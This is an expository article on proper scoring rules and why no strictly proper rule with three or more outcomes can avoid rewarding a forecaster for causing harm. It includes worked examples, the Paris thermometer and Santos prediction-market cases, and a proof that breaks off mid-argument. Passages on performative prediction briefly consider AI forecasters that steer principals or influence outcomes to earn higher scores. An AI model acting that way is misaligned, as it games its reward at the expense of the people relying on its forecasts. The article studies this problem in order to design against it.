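# Why no scoring rule can both elicit a full honest forecast and never reward the forecaster for causing harm

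## How scoring rules reward honest forecasts, and the assumption they rest on

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probabilities the forecaster reported and the outcome that occurred. Weather forecasters and statisticians have used such rules since the mid-twentieth century, both to grade forecasts and to give forecasters a reason to be honest. Under the rules in common use, a forecaster gets the highest expected payment only by reporting exactly what it believes.

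That guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, considered two cases in which a forecaster can. Both involve a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price works as a forecast. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may give a trader a reason to commit one. A company's internal market on whether it will successfully release a product may give an employee a reason to sabotage the release. In both cases, the person can forecast the outcome accurately because they plan to cause it, and the market pays them for that accuracy.

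The same difficulty arises for any principal, meaning the person or institution that asks for a forecast, pays for it and cares which outcome occurs. The principal wants payments that encourage the forecaster to report everything they believe and never reward them for making the outcome worse. Several theorems show that, in general, no scoring rule achieves both.

Paris may have seen a real instance in April 2026, though nobody has proved it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) reported that the national weather agency, Météo-France, had filed a complaint about tampering with the system that measures the city's daily temperatures at Charles de Gaulle airport. Users of Polymarket, an American betting platform, had twice that month won bets on unexpected temperature spikes. On 6 April the reading rose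 four degrees in twelve minutes and fell back five minutes later, while other stations recorded nothing similar, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). On 15 April it jumped again, and an anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22 °C collected $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The sensor stood beside a public road behind a barrier one metre high, with no camera on it, and one meteorologist's best guess was that someone had used a hair dryer. By late April the police had arrested no one. If the suspicion is right, warming the thermometer was enough to win the bets, because the contracts paid on the recorded temperature.

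### Paying for probabilities

Take an event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0). The forecaster believes that the event has probability q and reports a probability r, which may or may not equal q. A scoring rule S specifies two payments for every possible report: S(r,1) if the event happens and S(r,0) if it does not. Before the outcome is in, the forecaster can only work out its expected score, which weights each payment by the probability the forecaster gives to it:

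expected score = q · S(r,1) + (1 − q) · S(r,0)

With more than two outcomes, the report is a list of probabilities, and the expected score is still a weighted average, taken over all the outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the standard definitions in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A rule is proper if an honest report (r = q) achieves the highest possible expected score whatever the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if no other report does.

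Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the principal pays r when the event happens and 1 − r when it does not, so that the payment is the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This increases with r, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

Squaring the error cures this. The binary quadratic rule pays

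S(r,1) = 1 − (1 − r)²

S(r,0) = 1 − r²

and so deducts from a full payment of 1 the squared distance between the report and what happened. It is the score Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, with 1 added so that payments run from 0 to 1. The logarithmic rule is the other standard choice. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred: ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not. These payments are never positive, which sounds harsh but is harmless, since adding the same sum to every payment changes nobody's incentives.

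Here is how a forecaster who believes 0.7 fares under both rules with four different reports.

| Report r | Quadratic payment if the event happens | Quadratic payment if it does not | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

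The honest report has the highest expected score in both columns. The quadratic rule produces this result because of how the payment changes with the report. If a forecaster who believes the event has a 0.7 chance of happening raises the report slightly from r = 0.7, the payment rises at a rate of 2(1 − r) = 0.6 if the event happens and falls at a rate of 2r = 1.4 if it does not. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, so they cancel. Raising the report increases the expected payment when r is below 0.7 and reduces it when r is above 0.7, so the expected payment is highest at 0.7.

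The same fact holds for every belief, as a little algebra shows. The expected quadratic score rearranges to

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term contains the report. It is zero when r = q and negative otherwise. Theorists call this shortfall the divergence, the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting r when the true distribution is q. For the quadratic rule, the divergence is the squared gap, which is why reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both lose 0.04 in the table. For the logarithmic rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lopsided. Reporting 0.9 lowers the expected score by about 0.15, and reporting 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.08. This divergence also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen loses without bound.

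A scoring rule must be strictly proper, not just proper, to give forecasters a reason to report their exact probabilities. A rule that pays every forecaster the same fixed fee is proper, because no report earns more than an honest one, but it gives them no reason to be honest. Another proper rule pays 1 if the report was on the right side of one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.9 has no reason to lie under this rule, but also no reason to say 0.9 rather than 0.6. The principal learns which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely.

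### The function behind every proper rule

Infinitely many rules besides the quadratic and the logarithmic are proper, and all proper rules are built the same way. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery stated this result in its usual modern form in 2007, though its core dates to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The construction starts from the honest-score function G, where G(q) is the expected score of an honest report when the outcome distribution is q. For the quadratic rule, setting r = q in the expression above gives G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). For the logarithmic rule, G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

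Both functions are convex: their graphs are bowl-shaped, and a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem is that a rule is proper exactly when one can build it from a convex G by the recipe

S(r,1) = G(r) + (1 − r) · G′(r)

S(r,0) = G(r) − r · G′(r)

and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. (The theorem needs a mild technical condition, that honest reports have finite expected scores.) Here G′(r) is the slope of G at r. Where the curve has a corner and so no single slope, any subgradient will do, that is, the slope of any line that touches the curve at that point and nowhere rises above it.

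The recipe can be shown on a graph with q on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and G(q) on the vertical axis. For the quadratic rule, the curve starts at height 1 on the left edge, falls to 0.75 in the middle and rises back to 1 on the right edge. At q = 0.7, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4. The tangent line at that point reaches height 0.91 at the right edge, which is the payment for a report of 0.7 if the event happens. It reaches 0.51 at the left edge, which is the payment if the event does not happen. Choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent line, and the line's heights at the two edges are the two payments.

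The height of the line at any belief in between is the expected score of that report for a forecaster with that belief. If a forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, the expected score is the height at 0.7 of the tangent drawn at 0.9, which is 0.75. The curve's height at 0.7 is 0.79, and the gap of 0.04 is the divergence again. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

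Conversely, every proper rule has a convex G. Under any rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight-line function of the belief q, because q only weights two fixed payments. If the rule is proper, an honest forecaster is always on the highest of these lines at its own belief, so G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex. The rule that paid for being on the right side of one half has a V-shaped G. All the tangents along either arm of the V coincide, so a forecaster who believes 0.9 loses nothing by reporting 0.6.

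With three or more outcomes, G is a surface over all the possible lists of probabilities, a bowl standing on a triangle in the case of three, and tangent planes take the place of tangent lines. If e(i) stands for the forecast that gives outcome i all the probability, the payment when outcome i occurs is

S(r,i) = G(r) + G′(r) · (e(i) − r)

which reads, as before, "go to the tangent at the report and see how high it is at the corner for outcome i".

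Many familiar rules are also symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "happens" and "does not happen" leaves the scores unchanged. For example, a report of 0.9 on an event that occurs earns the same as a report of 0.1 on an event that does not. The graph of G is then symmetric about one half, and because G is strictly convex, it is lowest at one half and rises all the way to both edges. The minimum is at one half because, for any other q, G has the same value at q and 1 − q, and strict convexity makes its value at their midpoint, one half, lower.

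So symmetric rules give honest forecasters higher scores, on average, when the outcome is more certain. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.75 on a coin toss, 0.91 on an event with a chance of 0.9 (or 0.1), and 1 on a sure thing. The rule deducts points for the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and even an honest forecast of a coin toss is far from either outcome.

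The scoring rule need not be symmetric, however. If the principal adds a fixed bonus c whenever the event happens, regardless of the report, this adds the straight line cq to G. The addition tilts the curve and moves its lowest point, but doesn't change the gap between the curve and any of its tangents. Honesty therefore remains optimal, but the forecaster now has a different stake in whether the event happens.

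### An event nobody can influence

All of this treats q, the probability of the outcome, as given. The forecaster chooses the report r, and incentives can change only that report. McCarthy's early paper, "Measures of the value of information", states this premise as its fourth assumption, which Boeken and colleagues quote as "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

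For tomorrow's rain that is about as safe as assumptions get. (The Paris case is a reminder that it has to cover the rain gauge as well, since a rule pays on the outcome as somebody records it.) For much of what companies and governments want forecasts about, it is plainly false. What goes wrong is easiest to see by splitting the expected score of any proper rule in two:

expected score = G(q) − divergence between r and q

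A strictly proper rule controls the second term, and McCarthy's assumption keeps the first term fixed. Without that assumption, the forecaster can raise its payment by moving q to wherever G is higher and then honestly reporting the new q. Suppose a product has an even chance of shipping, and an employee is paid the quadratic score for forecasting whether it will. An honest forecast earns the employee 0.75. If the employee can make sure the product fails, the honest report becomes 0 and the payment rises to 1. Making sure the product ships would also raise the payment to 1, so the rule gives the employee no reason to prefer either outcome, and breaking a product is usually less work than finishing it. The forecast doesn't reveal the sabotage, because it is correct.

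Markets can make the incentive to cause harm much stronger. In the market scoring rule, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the market's forecast from p to r receives the score for r minus the score for p. A trader who shifts the true probability to q and reports it honestly therefore has an expected gain equal to the divergence between p and q, which is largest when the trader brings about the outcome with the lowest market probability. If the market puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 and uses the quadratic rule, a trader who carries one out gains 0.81, while a trader who removes all danger of an attack gains 0.01.

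In these cases the forecaster takes an outcome-changing action, which is anything other than the forecast itself that alters the probabilities. The obvious remedy is to bar anyone with that power from forecasting. Some prediction markets do forbid trading by people who can influence the event, whether or not they use that influence, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* (2026). In July 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. George Santos, a former congressman, had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, then stayed away while holding a position that paid if he was absent. The Commission based its finding on his control over the event and on misleading posts that moved the price. It did not establish that he missed the speech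 for the money, and his lawyer blamed a winter storm, according to CBS News' *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi trades*.

A ban of this kind works only where the organiser knows who has influence, and the Paris account was anonymous. Even a perfectly enforced ban would lose the information the principal wanted to buy, because the people who know most about whether a product will ship are the people building it.

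McCarthy's assumption can fail even when the forecaster does nothing except forecast. For example, if drivers hear a forecast of heavy traffic and take another road, the traffic never comes. Such a forecast is performative because publishing it changes the probabilities of the outcomes it is about. The forecaster can no longer choose r with q held fixed, because q now depends on r, and honest reporting becomes harder to define.

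The assumption can also fail through the principal, whom McCarthy's wording covers too. A manager choosing between two plans may ask for a conditional forecast, which gives one forecast for each plan, and then adopt the plan that looks better. The forecast then influences the manager's choice, which influences the event. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes the resulting conflict of interest, in which a forecaster that cares only about predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer the principal towards the more predictable action. If a mediocre plan has an almost certain result and a better plan's result is highly uncertain, a symmetric rule gives a higher expected score for forecasting the mediocre plan. The forecaster can get that plan adopted by understating the better plan's chance of success.

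## What counts as rewarding harm

An employee can earn more by breaking a product to make a forecast come true, and an adviser can earn more by talking a manager out of the better plan. Both leave the principal worse off. Proving anything about such cases requires an exact definition of a rule that never rewards harm. Shi and colleagues provided one, and they call rules that meet it principal-aligned.

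The standard has two ingredients. One is the principal's utility u(i), a number for how much the principal values outcome i. Averaging these numbers, weighted by the probabilities in a distribution q, gives the principal's mean utility under q. The other is a list of the outcome-changing actions open to the forecaster. Each entry on the list states that the forecaster can turn some distribution q into another distribution q′. A scoring rule is principal-aligned, for that u and that list, if it meets this condition:

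whenever the forecaster can turn q into q′, and q′ has the lower mean utility, the expected score under q′ is no higher than under q.

Whether a rule is principal-aligned depends on both the rule and the list of changes that count as harmful. A rule that pays extra for a successful launch may be aligned with the company's interests but badly misaligned with those of a rival who wants the launch to fail. If the list is empty, as McCarthy assumed for forecasters, every rule is principal-aligned. The most demanding list contains every possible change from one distribution to another.

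### The temptation under the quadratic rule

Suppose outcome 1 is the good one, such as a product shipping on time. Once the forecaster has reported r, the difference between the two quadratic payments is

S(r,1) − S(r,0) = r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1

This is the forecaster's stake in the good outcome. It is positive for reports above one half, zero at one half and negative below it. Suppose an employee reported a 0.2 chance of release in the spring, but the work went better than expected and the product is now finished and due for release tomorrow. If it ships, the employee collects 0.36. If something goes wrong overnight and it doesn't ship, the employee collects 0.96. The employee therefore gains 0.6 by turning a certain release into a certain failure. Smaller acts of sabotage earn proportionally less, so an action that lowers the chance of release by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to the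 expected payment.

The quadratic rule is therefore not principal-aligned if the list includes sabotage. The logarithmic rule is worse, because the forecaster's stake in the good outcome, ln r − ln(1 − r), has no lower limit as the report r approaches zero. The stake is about −1.4 at a report of 0.2 and about −4.6 at 0.01.

### Acting before or after the report

The employee in this example made an honest forecast and only later found a chance to profit from failure. Someone who sees the chance in advance can earn more by planning the sabotage and reporting 0 from the start. The planner earns the same whether the sabotage comes before or after the report, as long as the report takes it into account.

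The table gives the expected quadratic score of a forecaster who can make failure certain, for four starting probabilities of success.

| Chance of success if left alone | Reports honestly and does nothing | Reports honestly, then finds a chance to cause failure | Plans the failure and reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 1 |

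A forecaster who has already reported 0.6 or 0.9 loses by causing failure, because they gave success the higher probability. The planner gains in every row. The last two columns differ by the divergence, which here is the square of the starting probability. This is the penalty for a report that the sabotage has made wrong, which the planner avoids.

With two outcomes, a smooth G and no limit on the forecaster's actions, a rule never rewards harm after the report exactly when it never rewards planned harm. Both tests require that G never decrease as the good outcome becomes more likely, because the slope of G at the report is the payment for the good outcome minus the payment for the bad one. If the forecaster's actions are limited, the two tests can give different results. Suppose the only possible action is to turn a 0.6 chance of success into certain failure. Under the quadratic rule, an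 honest forecaster has no reason to take that action if the opportunity arises unexpectedly after the report, but has a good reason to take it if they foresaw the opportunity before reporting.

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a model by Shi and colleagues in which experts act after they report. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies markets with a similar order, where two players cast "votes" that help decide the outcome after trading, much as a member of Congress might trade on a bill before voting on it. In both models, forecasters can take their later actions into account when they report or trade.

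A performative forecast influences the event it predicts, without any separate action by the forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world through the prediction itself. A rule may be principal-aligned with respect to sabotage and still reward this influence. When a forecast is performative, an honest one must remain correct after people have reacted to it.

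### Indifference to harm, and influence of any kind

The condition requires only that the forecaster's expected score be "no higher" after harm. A fixed fee satisfies this because the forecaster earns the same whatever happens, and so neither gains nor loses from harm. A principal might reasonably want a stricter condition, under which the expected score falls whenever mean utility falls. Paying the forecaster a share of the principal's gains would satisfy it, but the payment would then not depend on the report at all. The difference between the two conditions matters in practice because a forecaster who is exactly indifferent will respond to a small bribe or a wish to finish work early.

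An impossibility theorem is stronger if it requires only that a scoring rule not reward harm, rather than that it penalise harm. With three or more outcomes and no limit on actions, no strictly proper rule can even leave the forecaster indifferent to harm, so none can penalise it.

A stricter standard would remove every reward for influence, including rewards for helpful influence. No strictly proper rule for a single forecaster can meet it, even with two outcomes. If no change in q can raise G, then G is constant and therefore not strictly convex. The weaker standard allows rules that reward the forecaster for making good outcomes more likely, and with two outcomes some strictly proper rules meet it.

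A principal may object even to helpful influence, mostly because "helpful" means helpful according to u, and the principal has to write u down. If a manager's u counts releases but leaves out safety, an employee may raise the chance of release by skipping the tests, and the definition would not count this as harm. Shi and colleagues extended their model to cases where the principal's utility is uncertain, but a rule that rewarded no influence at all would not need the utility. Hudson aims at this stronger standard for forecasts that guide a choice of action, using competition between several forecasters to remove the incentive to influence that choice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write that highly capable AI forecasters would ideally not think about how to influence the world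 at all, and that the second-best is for them to choose good self-fulfilling forecasts over bad ones.

### Honest forecasts of harm

Suppose an insurer asks someone for the probability that a warehouse will burn down this year. The forecaster says 100% and then burns it down. The forecast is honest, since it matches what the forecaster believes, and it is perfectly accurate.

A report r is honest if it equals the probability q, whatever the value of q. Harm depends on that value. A strictly proper rule gives a false report a lower expected score than a true one, so an arsonist who reports q truthfully has done everything the rule was designed to encourage.

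How much arson raises a forecaster's expected score depends on what the forecaster would expect to score without it. If the warehouse had a 1% chance of burning anyway, an honest and idle forecaster already expects 0.9901 under the quadratic rule, so arson adds less than 0.01. Under the market scoring rule, a trader who found the market at 1% would gain 0.98 from arson. Both cases count as rewarding harm, because the definition requires only that harm raise the expected score. The size of the increase matters only when the principal is deciding how worried to be.

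A scoring rule can also avoid rewarding harm without eliciting an honest forecast, as a fixed fee does, so a principal who wants both properties has to check for both. Boeken and colleagues point out that some earlier work on forecasts that guide decisions combined the two into a single notion, which made this harder to see. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) separately defines when a score is compatible with the principal's interests: the forecasts that earn the highest expected score must be exactly those that lead to the highest expected utility. A forecast can be correct about the action the principal takes and still fail this test, because a false forecast about a better action led the principal not to take it. This condition is related to principal alignment, but it concerns harm done through the forecast, while principal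 alignment concerns harm done by other means.

### Forecasting one's own conduct

The conflict is sharpest when people forecast their own actions. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports a 20% chance of finishing a task scores 0.6 higher by not finishing it. They can do this without access to anyone else's work, by doing nothing. If the principal wants the task done, the rule clearly rewards harm.

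Oka and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem. A company wants photographs of a place and asks a worker for the probability that she will take them tomorrow in the daytime rather than at night. Her preference depends on the weather. In sunshine, daytime work is worth 10 to her and night work is worth nothing. In rain, daytime work is worth nothing and night work is worth 8. Under cloud, each is worth 5. She puts the chances of sun, cloud and rain at 70%, 20% and 10%. The company uses a scoring rule to pay her based on her forecast and the time she chooses.

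They prove that a worker who picks her best forecast and plan will make a self-fulfilling forecast, whatever her preferences, if and only if the rule is strictly proper. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it matches the probabilities in her plan and she still has no reason to depart from the plan once she sees the weather. The proof assumes that she is right about the chances of each kind of weather. A strictly proper rule thus gets an accurate forecast of a person's own conduct, just as it does of rain.

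The reward also changes what the worker does. When the largest possible reward is 5, she does best to forecast a 90% chance of working in the daytime and to work at night only if it rains. Doubling the largest reward to 10 makes her forecast daytime with certainty and work in the daytime even when it rains, giving up night work worth 8 to her to collect the 10. The reward is larger when her behaviour is more predictable, again because G is convex. Oka and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable with strictly proper rules, though it never exceeds the largest reward.

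Whether this counts as harm depends on u. The company in the model has no preference between day and night and only wants to know in advance, so a worker who sticks to her forecast helps it. If photographs taken in the rain were useless to the company, it would be paying the same amount for useless photographs.

In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012), the principal wants tasks finished sooner. A worker shares what they know with a manager, the manager predicts how long a task will take, and the worker then does it, either as fast as possible or more slowly. The obvious score for the manager deducts the squared error of the prediction. If the worker received the same score, finishing a job in four days when the forecast was six would earn them four points less than delaying it until day six.

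Their remedy starts from an observation that is nearly the definition of principal-aligned in miniature: the worker has no reason to slow down exactly when the score never rises with the completion time, whatever the prediction was. They then describe every smooth pair of scores for worker and manager that also makes the worker share information, makes the manager report the expected time honestly, and gives the two of them no reason to collude. One example, for a task that takes x days when the prediction was p and the longest allowable time is M, is

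score = C − 2Mx + 2px − p²

where C is a constant. An honest prediction of the average time maximises the expected score, and each day of delay costs 2(M − p) points, which is never negative. With a limit of ten days and a prediction of six, a day's delay costs eight points.

In this setting, then, a forecast of one's own work can be both honest and harmless. The manager reports only an average, not a probability for every possible completion time, and the worker can do harm only by delaying. Bacon and colleagues note that their result could also be derived from that of Shi and colleagues by choosing a suitable utility for the principal.

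The problem came from IBM. Since 2009, a system there called Blue Sheet had scored staff on predicted effort and actual completion times and publicly recognised the top scorers. Blue Sheet had none of the properties Bacon and colleagues wanted. They found some evidence that workers and managers were colluding, but much of the data was self-reported and they drew no firm conclusion.

### Conscience, law and effort

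Most people would not burn down a warehouse for a forecasting bonus, because they have morals, arson is a crime, and sabotage takes effort and could get them fired. Shi and colleagues leave out these deterrents by assuming that experts care only about the payment. One could object that their theorem therefore has little bearing on real forecasters.

This is fair as a point about behaviour. If a full score is worth $100, an employee who reported 0.2 could gain at most $60 by spoiling a finished product, and anyone who values their job at more than that will leave the product alone. A rule that is not principal-aligned may cause no harm, and when the principal knows that forecasters would lose something by acting harmfully, it can sometimes keep the reward smaller than that loss.

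The definition concerns the incentive that the payment adds, because the principal chooses the scoring rule but doesn't choose the forecaster's conscience and usually can't measure it. Bacon and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. They say that pay and promotion already encourage good work, so the score only needs to work with those incentives and not against them.

One can instead account for the forecaster's other interests. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert with a personal stake in the principal's decision. The principal adds a payment designed so that the stake and payment together form a proper scoring rule. If the principal is unsure how large the stake is, it cannot in general guarantee an honest report, but it can limit how far the report strays from honesty. The definition of principal-aligned leaves the stake out, so applying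 it doesn't require knowing the stake's size. Outside interests can also favor harm. An employee who holds shares in a rival company may already want the product to fail, and the $60 adds to that incentive.

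## Why three or more outcomes make the two aims incompatible

Suppose a project can end in failure, delay or success, and the manager who pays for a forecast values these outcomes at 0, 1 and 2. A forecast lists the probabilities of the three outcomes in that order. The forecast (0.5, 0, 0.5) means that failure and success are equally likely and delay is impossible, while (0, 1, 0) means that delay is certain. The manager's expected utility is 1 under both forecasts.

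A strictly proper rule must distinguish between the two, because a forecaster who believes in the coin toss must expect a lower score for announcing a delay. But a principal-aligned rule must give both the same expected score. Otherwise the forecaster would gain by turning the lower-scoring situation into the higher-scoring one, even if the change did a little damage.

This conflict arises whenever there are at least three outcomes and the principal does not value them all equally, because some different distributions then have the same mean utility. With two outcomes of different value, the conflict disappears because the mean utility determines the whole distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about the mean in a related problem in *Decision Scoring Rules*.

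### The premises

The theorem is that with three or more outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule is principal-aligned. It rests on six premises:

1. The forecaster maximises its expected score and cares about nothing else.
2. Outcome-changing actions cost the forecaster nothing.
3. The forecaster can shift probability in every direction, from any outcomes to any others and in any proportions.
4. The score depends only on the report and the outcome.
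5. The principal's utility u is known, and it is not the same for every outcome.
6. Strict properness covers every distribution the forecaster might believe in.

Some of these premises are less restrictive than they look. Changing the forecaster's attitude to risk, for example, does not make the two aims compatible. A forecaster who dislikes risk may value a payment of 10 at less than twice a payment of 5, which seems to violate the first premise. But the value it places on each payment is also a function of the report and the outcome, so the same proof works with that value as the score.

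Subtracting a baseline does not help either. In a market scoring rule, the baseline is an earlier forecast that the trader cannot change. Given that forecast, the payment depends only on the trader's own report and the outcome.

The theorem holds even when the principal knows u and can design the rule around it, which makes the principal's task easier. If the principal valued every outcome equally, nothing would count as harm and every rule would be principal-aligned.

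### How alignment fixes the payments

We first consider harm done after the report. The report r is then fixed, and it determines a payment S(r,i) for each outcome i. We write m(q) for the mean utility under a distribution q.

The first step is to show that two distributions with equal mean utility must give the forecaster equal expected payments. Suppose they don't: p and q have the same mean utility, but the expected payment is higher under q. Let the forecaster turn p into a mixture that is almost entirely q, with a tiny extra chance of the worst outcome. The principal's mean utility is now slightly lower than it was under p. The expected payment is slightly lower than under q, but if the extra chance is small enough, it is still higher than under p. The forecaster has gained by doing harm, which alignment forbids. (If p and q contain only worst outcomes already, nothing worse is available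 to mix in. In that case start from p with a tiny chance of the best outcome added, and turn that into q.)

The second step compares each outcome with a gamble. Let w be the worst outcome and t the best. For any outcome i, some gamble between t and w has a mean utility of exactly u(i). The chance of t in that gamble is

λ = (u(i) − u(w)) / (u(t) − u(w))

By the first step, the payment for outcome i must equal the expected payment of this gamble, so

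S(r,i) = λ · S(r,t) + (1 − λ) · S(r,w)

Because λ rises in a straight line with u(i), so does the payment. For every report r there are two numbers, a(r) and b(r), such that

S(r,i) = a(r) · u(i) + b(r)

The slope a(r) cannot be negative. If it were, the worst outcome would pay more than the best, and the forecaster could profit by turning certain success into certain failure. For each report, the points on a graph of payments against utility must therefore lie on a straight line that is flat or slopes upwards.

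Honest reporting comes in at the last step. Averaging the payments over a distribution q gives

expected score of reporting r = a(r) · m(q) + b(r)

The expected score depends on the forecaster's distribution only through its mean utility. A forecaster who believes in the coin toss and one who believes in a certain delay therefore expect the same score from any given report. If the rule is proper, announcing a certain delay maximizes the second forecaster's expected score, so it also maximizes the first's. The first forecaster can then misreport without lowering their expected score, so the rule isn't strictly proper.

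The honest score is the best score available at each belief, so G(q) also depends only on m(q). *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves more generally that when a rule asks for a summary of the forecaster's belief, G must be flat across any set of beliefs that share a best report, but a strictly convex G has no flat stretches of any kind.

### Small shifts are enough

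In the proof, the forecaster could replace one distribution with any other. Most forecasters have less power than that. An employee, for example, might be able to change the chance of success by only one percentage point. The conclusion still holds because, for a fixed report, the expected score is linear in the probabilities.

Suppose that turning q into q′ would lower the principal's mean utility by 0.16 and raise the expected score by 0.4. If the forecaster can move only a hundredth of the way from q to q′, the principal loses 0.0016 and the forecaster gains 0.004, so the change is still harmful and still rewarded. If the forecaster can make tiny shifts in all directions, a ban on rewarding tiny harms is therefore as demanding as a ban on rewarding harms of every size. Similarly, Frongillo and Kash show that a scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can gain by misreporting slightly, because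 any rule that rewards large lies also rewards some small ones.

The kinds of change a worker can make to the outcome matter more than the size of those changes. In the model by Bacon and colleagues, a worker can only lengthen a task, so a score can include a curved function of the completion time as long as a longer time never raises the total score. If the worker could also swap a steady method for a gamble with the same average time, a curved function could reward taking the gamble or avoiding it. If the worker could change the outcome in any way, the payment would have to be a linear function of the principal's utility.

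### What the principal can still learn

Rules with straight-line payments are not useless. They can elicit the mean utility, and they can do so strictly. Choose a convex function h that never decreases, and let the forecaster report a single number m, its estimate of the mean utility. Then pay

h(m) + h′(m) · (u(i) − m)

when outcome i occurs. This is the tangent recipe for two outcomes with mean utility in place of probability, and it works for the same reason. Cai, Mahdian and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals*, give a short proof of the two-outcome version, which carries over almost line by line. If h is strictly convex, only the true mean earns the highest expected payment.

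Take h(m) = m². The payment is then 2m · u(i) − m². A forecaster who reports 1 receives −1 for failure, 1 for delay and 3 for success, so its expected payment is 1 under both the coin toss and the certain delay. If it reports 1.5 instead, its expected payment is 0.75 under either. The manager gets an exact estimate of how good the project's prospects are on average, but has no reason to trust anything the forecaster adds about the chance of failure.

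That missing information matters a great deal if the manager needs to prepare for failure. A certain delay calls for a new schedule, while an even chance of failure may call for insurance. The problem is more obvious when two outcomes have equal utility. An insurer who would lose the same amount from a fire as from a flood must pay the forecaster the same after either one, so the forecaster has no financial incentive to reveal which is more likely.

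Earlier work on eliciting averages led to the same formula. Bacon and colleagues build on a 1971 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which describes all smooth rules that elicit the mean of a quantity. These rules have the tangent form plus any function of the outcome alone. Alignment with no limit on actions also requires that this extra function be a straight line in utility and that the total slope never be negative. Bacon and colleagues' example for a task of x days satisfies both conditions if the principal's utility is −x.

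For forecasters with no limit on their actions, the straight-line form and the convex h describe every rule that is both proper and principal-aligned after the report. Where h has a corner, any non-negative tangent slope works. Shi and colleagues were the first to characterise all principal-aligned proper rules. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the setting as a one-round market in which each agent takes part once and the principal's utility for each outcome is given. Because agents trade only once, they cannot profit from misleading the market early and correcting it later, so the only remaining problem is actions that change the outcome.

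A rule can encourage forecasting, by Shi, Conitzer and Guo's (2009) measure, without being strictly proper. *Erratum to Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* says that a proper rule "provides incentive c" if no constant dummy report is always within c of the best expected payment. For every report that a lazy forecaster might send without thinking, there is then some distribution under which an honest report would have earned at least c more in expectation. The rule with h(m) = m² provides an incentive of 1, because the safest dummy report, a mean of 1, earns 1 less than an honest report would if failure or success is certain. The rule therefore discourages laziness but still does not distinguish the coin toss from the certain delay.

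Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that when an expert recommends an action, the principal can strictly elicit only the expected utility of that action's outcome.

Uncertainty about u can remove even this much. Suppose the manager is unsure whether a delay is worth 1 or 1.5 and wants a rule that never rewards harm under either value. The payment for delay must lie halfway from the failure payment to the success payment if delay is worth 1, and three quarters of the way if it is worth 1.5. Both can hold only if all three payments are equal. The payment then doesn't depend on the outcome, so a proper rule can only pay a fixed fee.

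### Harm planned before the report

A forecaster who plans ahead first chooses a distribution q and then reports it honestly, so its expected score is G(q). The alignment condition then requires G(q′) to be no higher than G(q) whenever q′ has a lower mean utility than q. A strictly convex G always violates this condition.

The possible forecasts for the project form a triangle with a corner for each outcome. Those with a mean utility of 1 lie on a straight line from the delay corner to the coin toss, at the middle of the opposite side. The forecasts with any other mean utility, except the lowest and highest, form a line parallel to it. With more than three outcomes, these lines become flat slices that contain many lines. G is strictly convex, so its graph over the triangle is a bowl that is not level along any straight line.

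Let x be any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, and let p and q be the ends of a short line segment centred on x along which mean utility is constant. Because G is strictly convex, G(x) is less than the average of G(p) and G(q), so at least one of G(p) and G(q) is greater than G(x). Suppose G(p) is greater.

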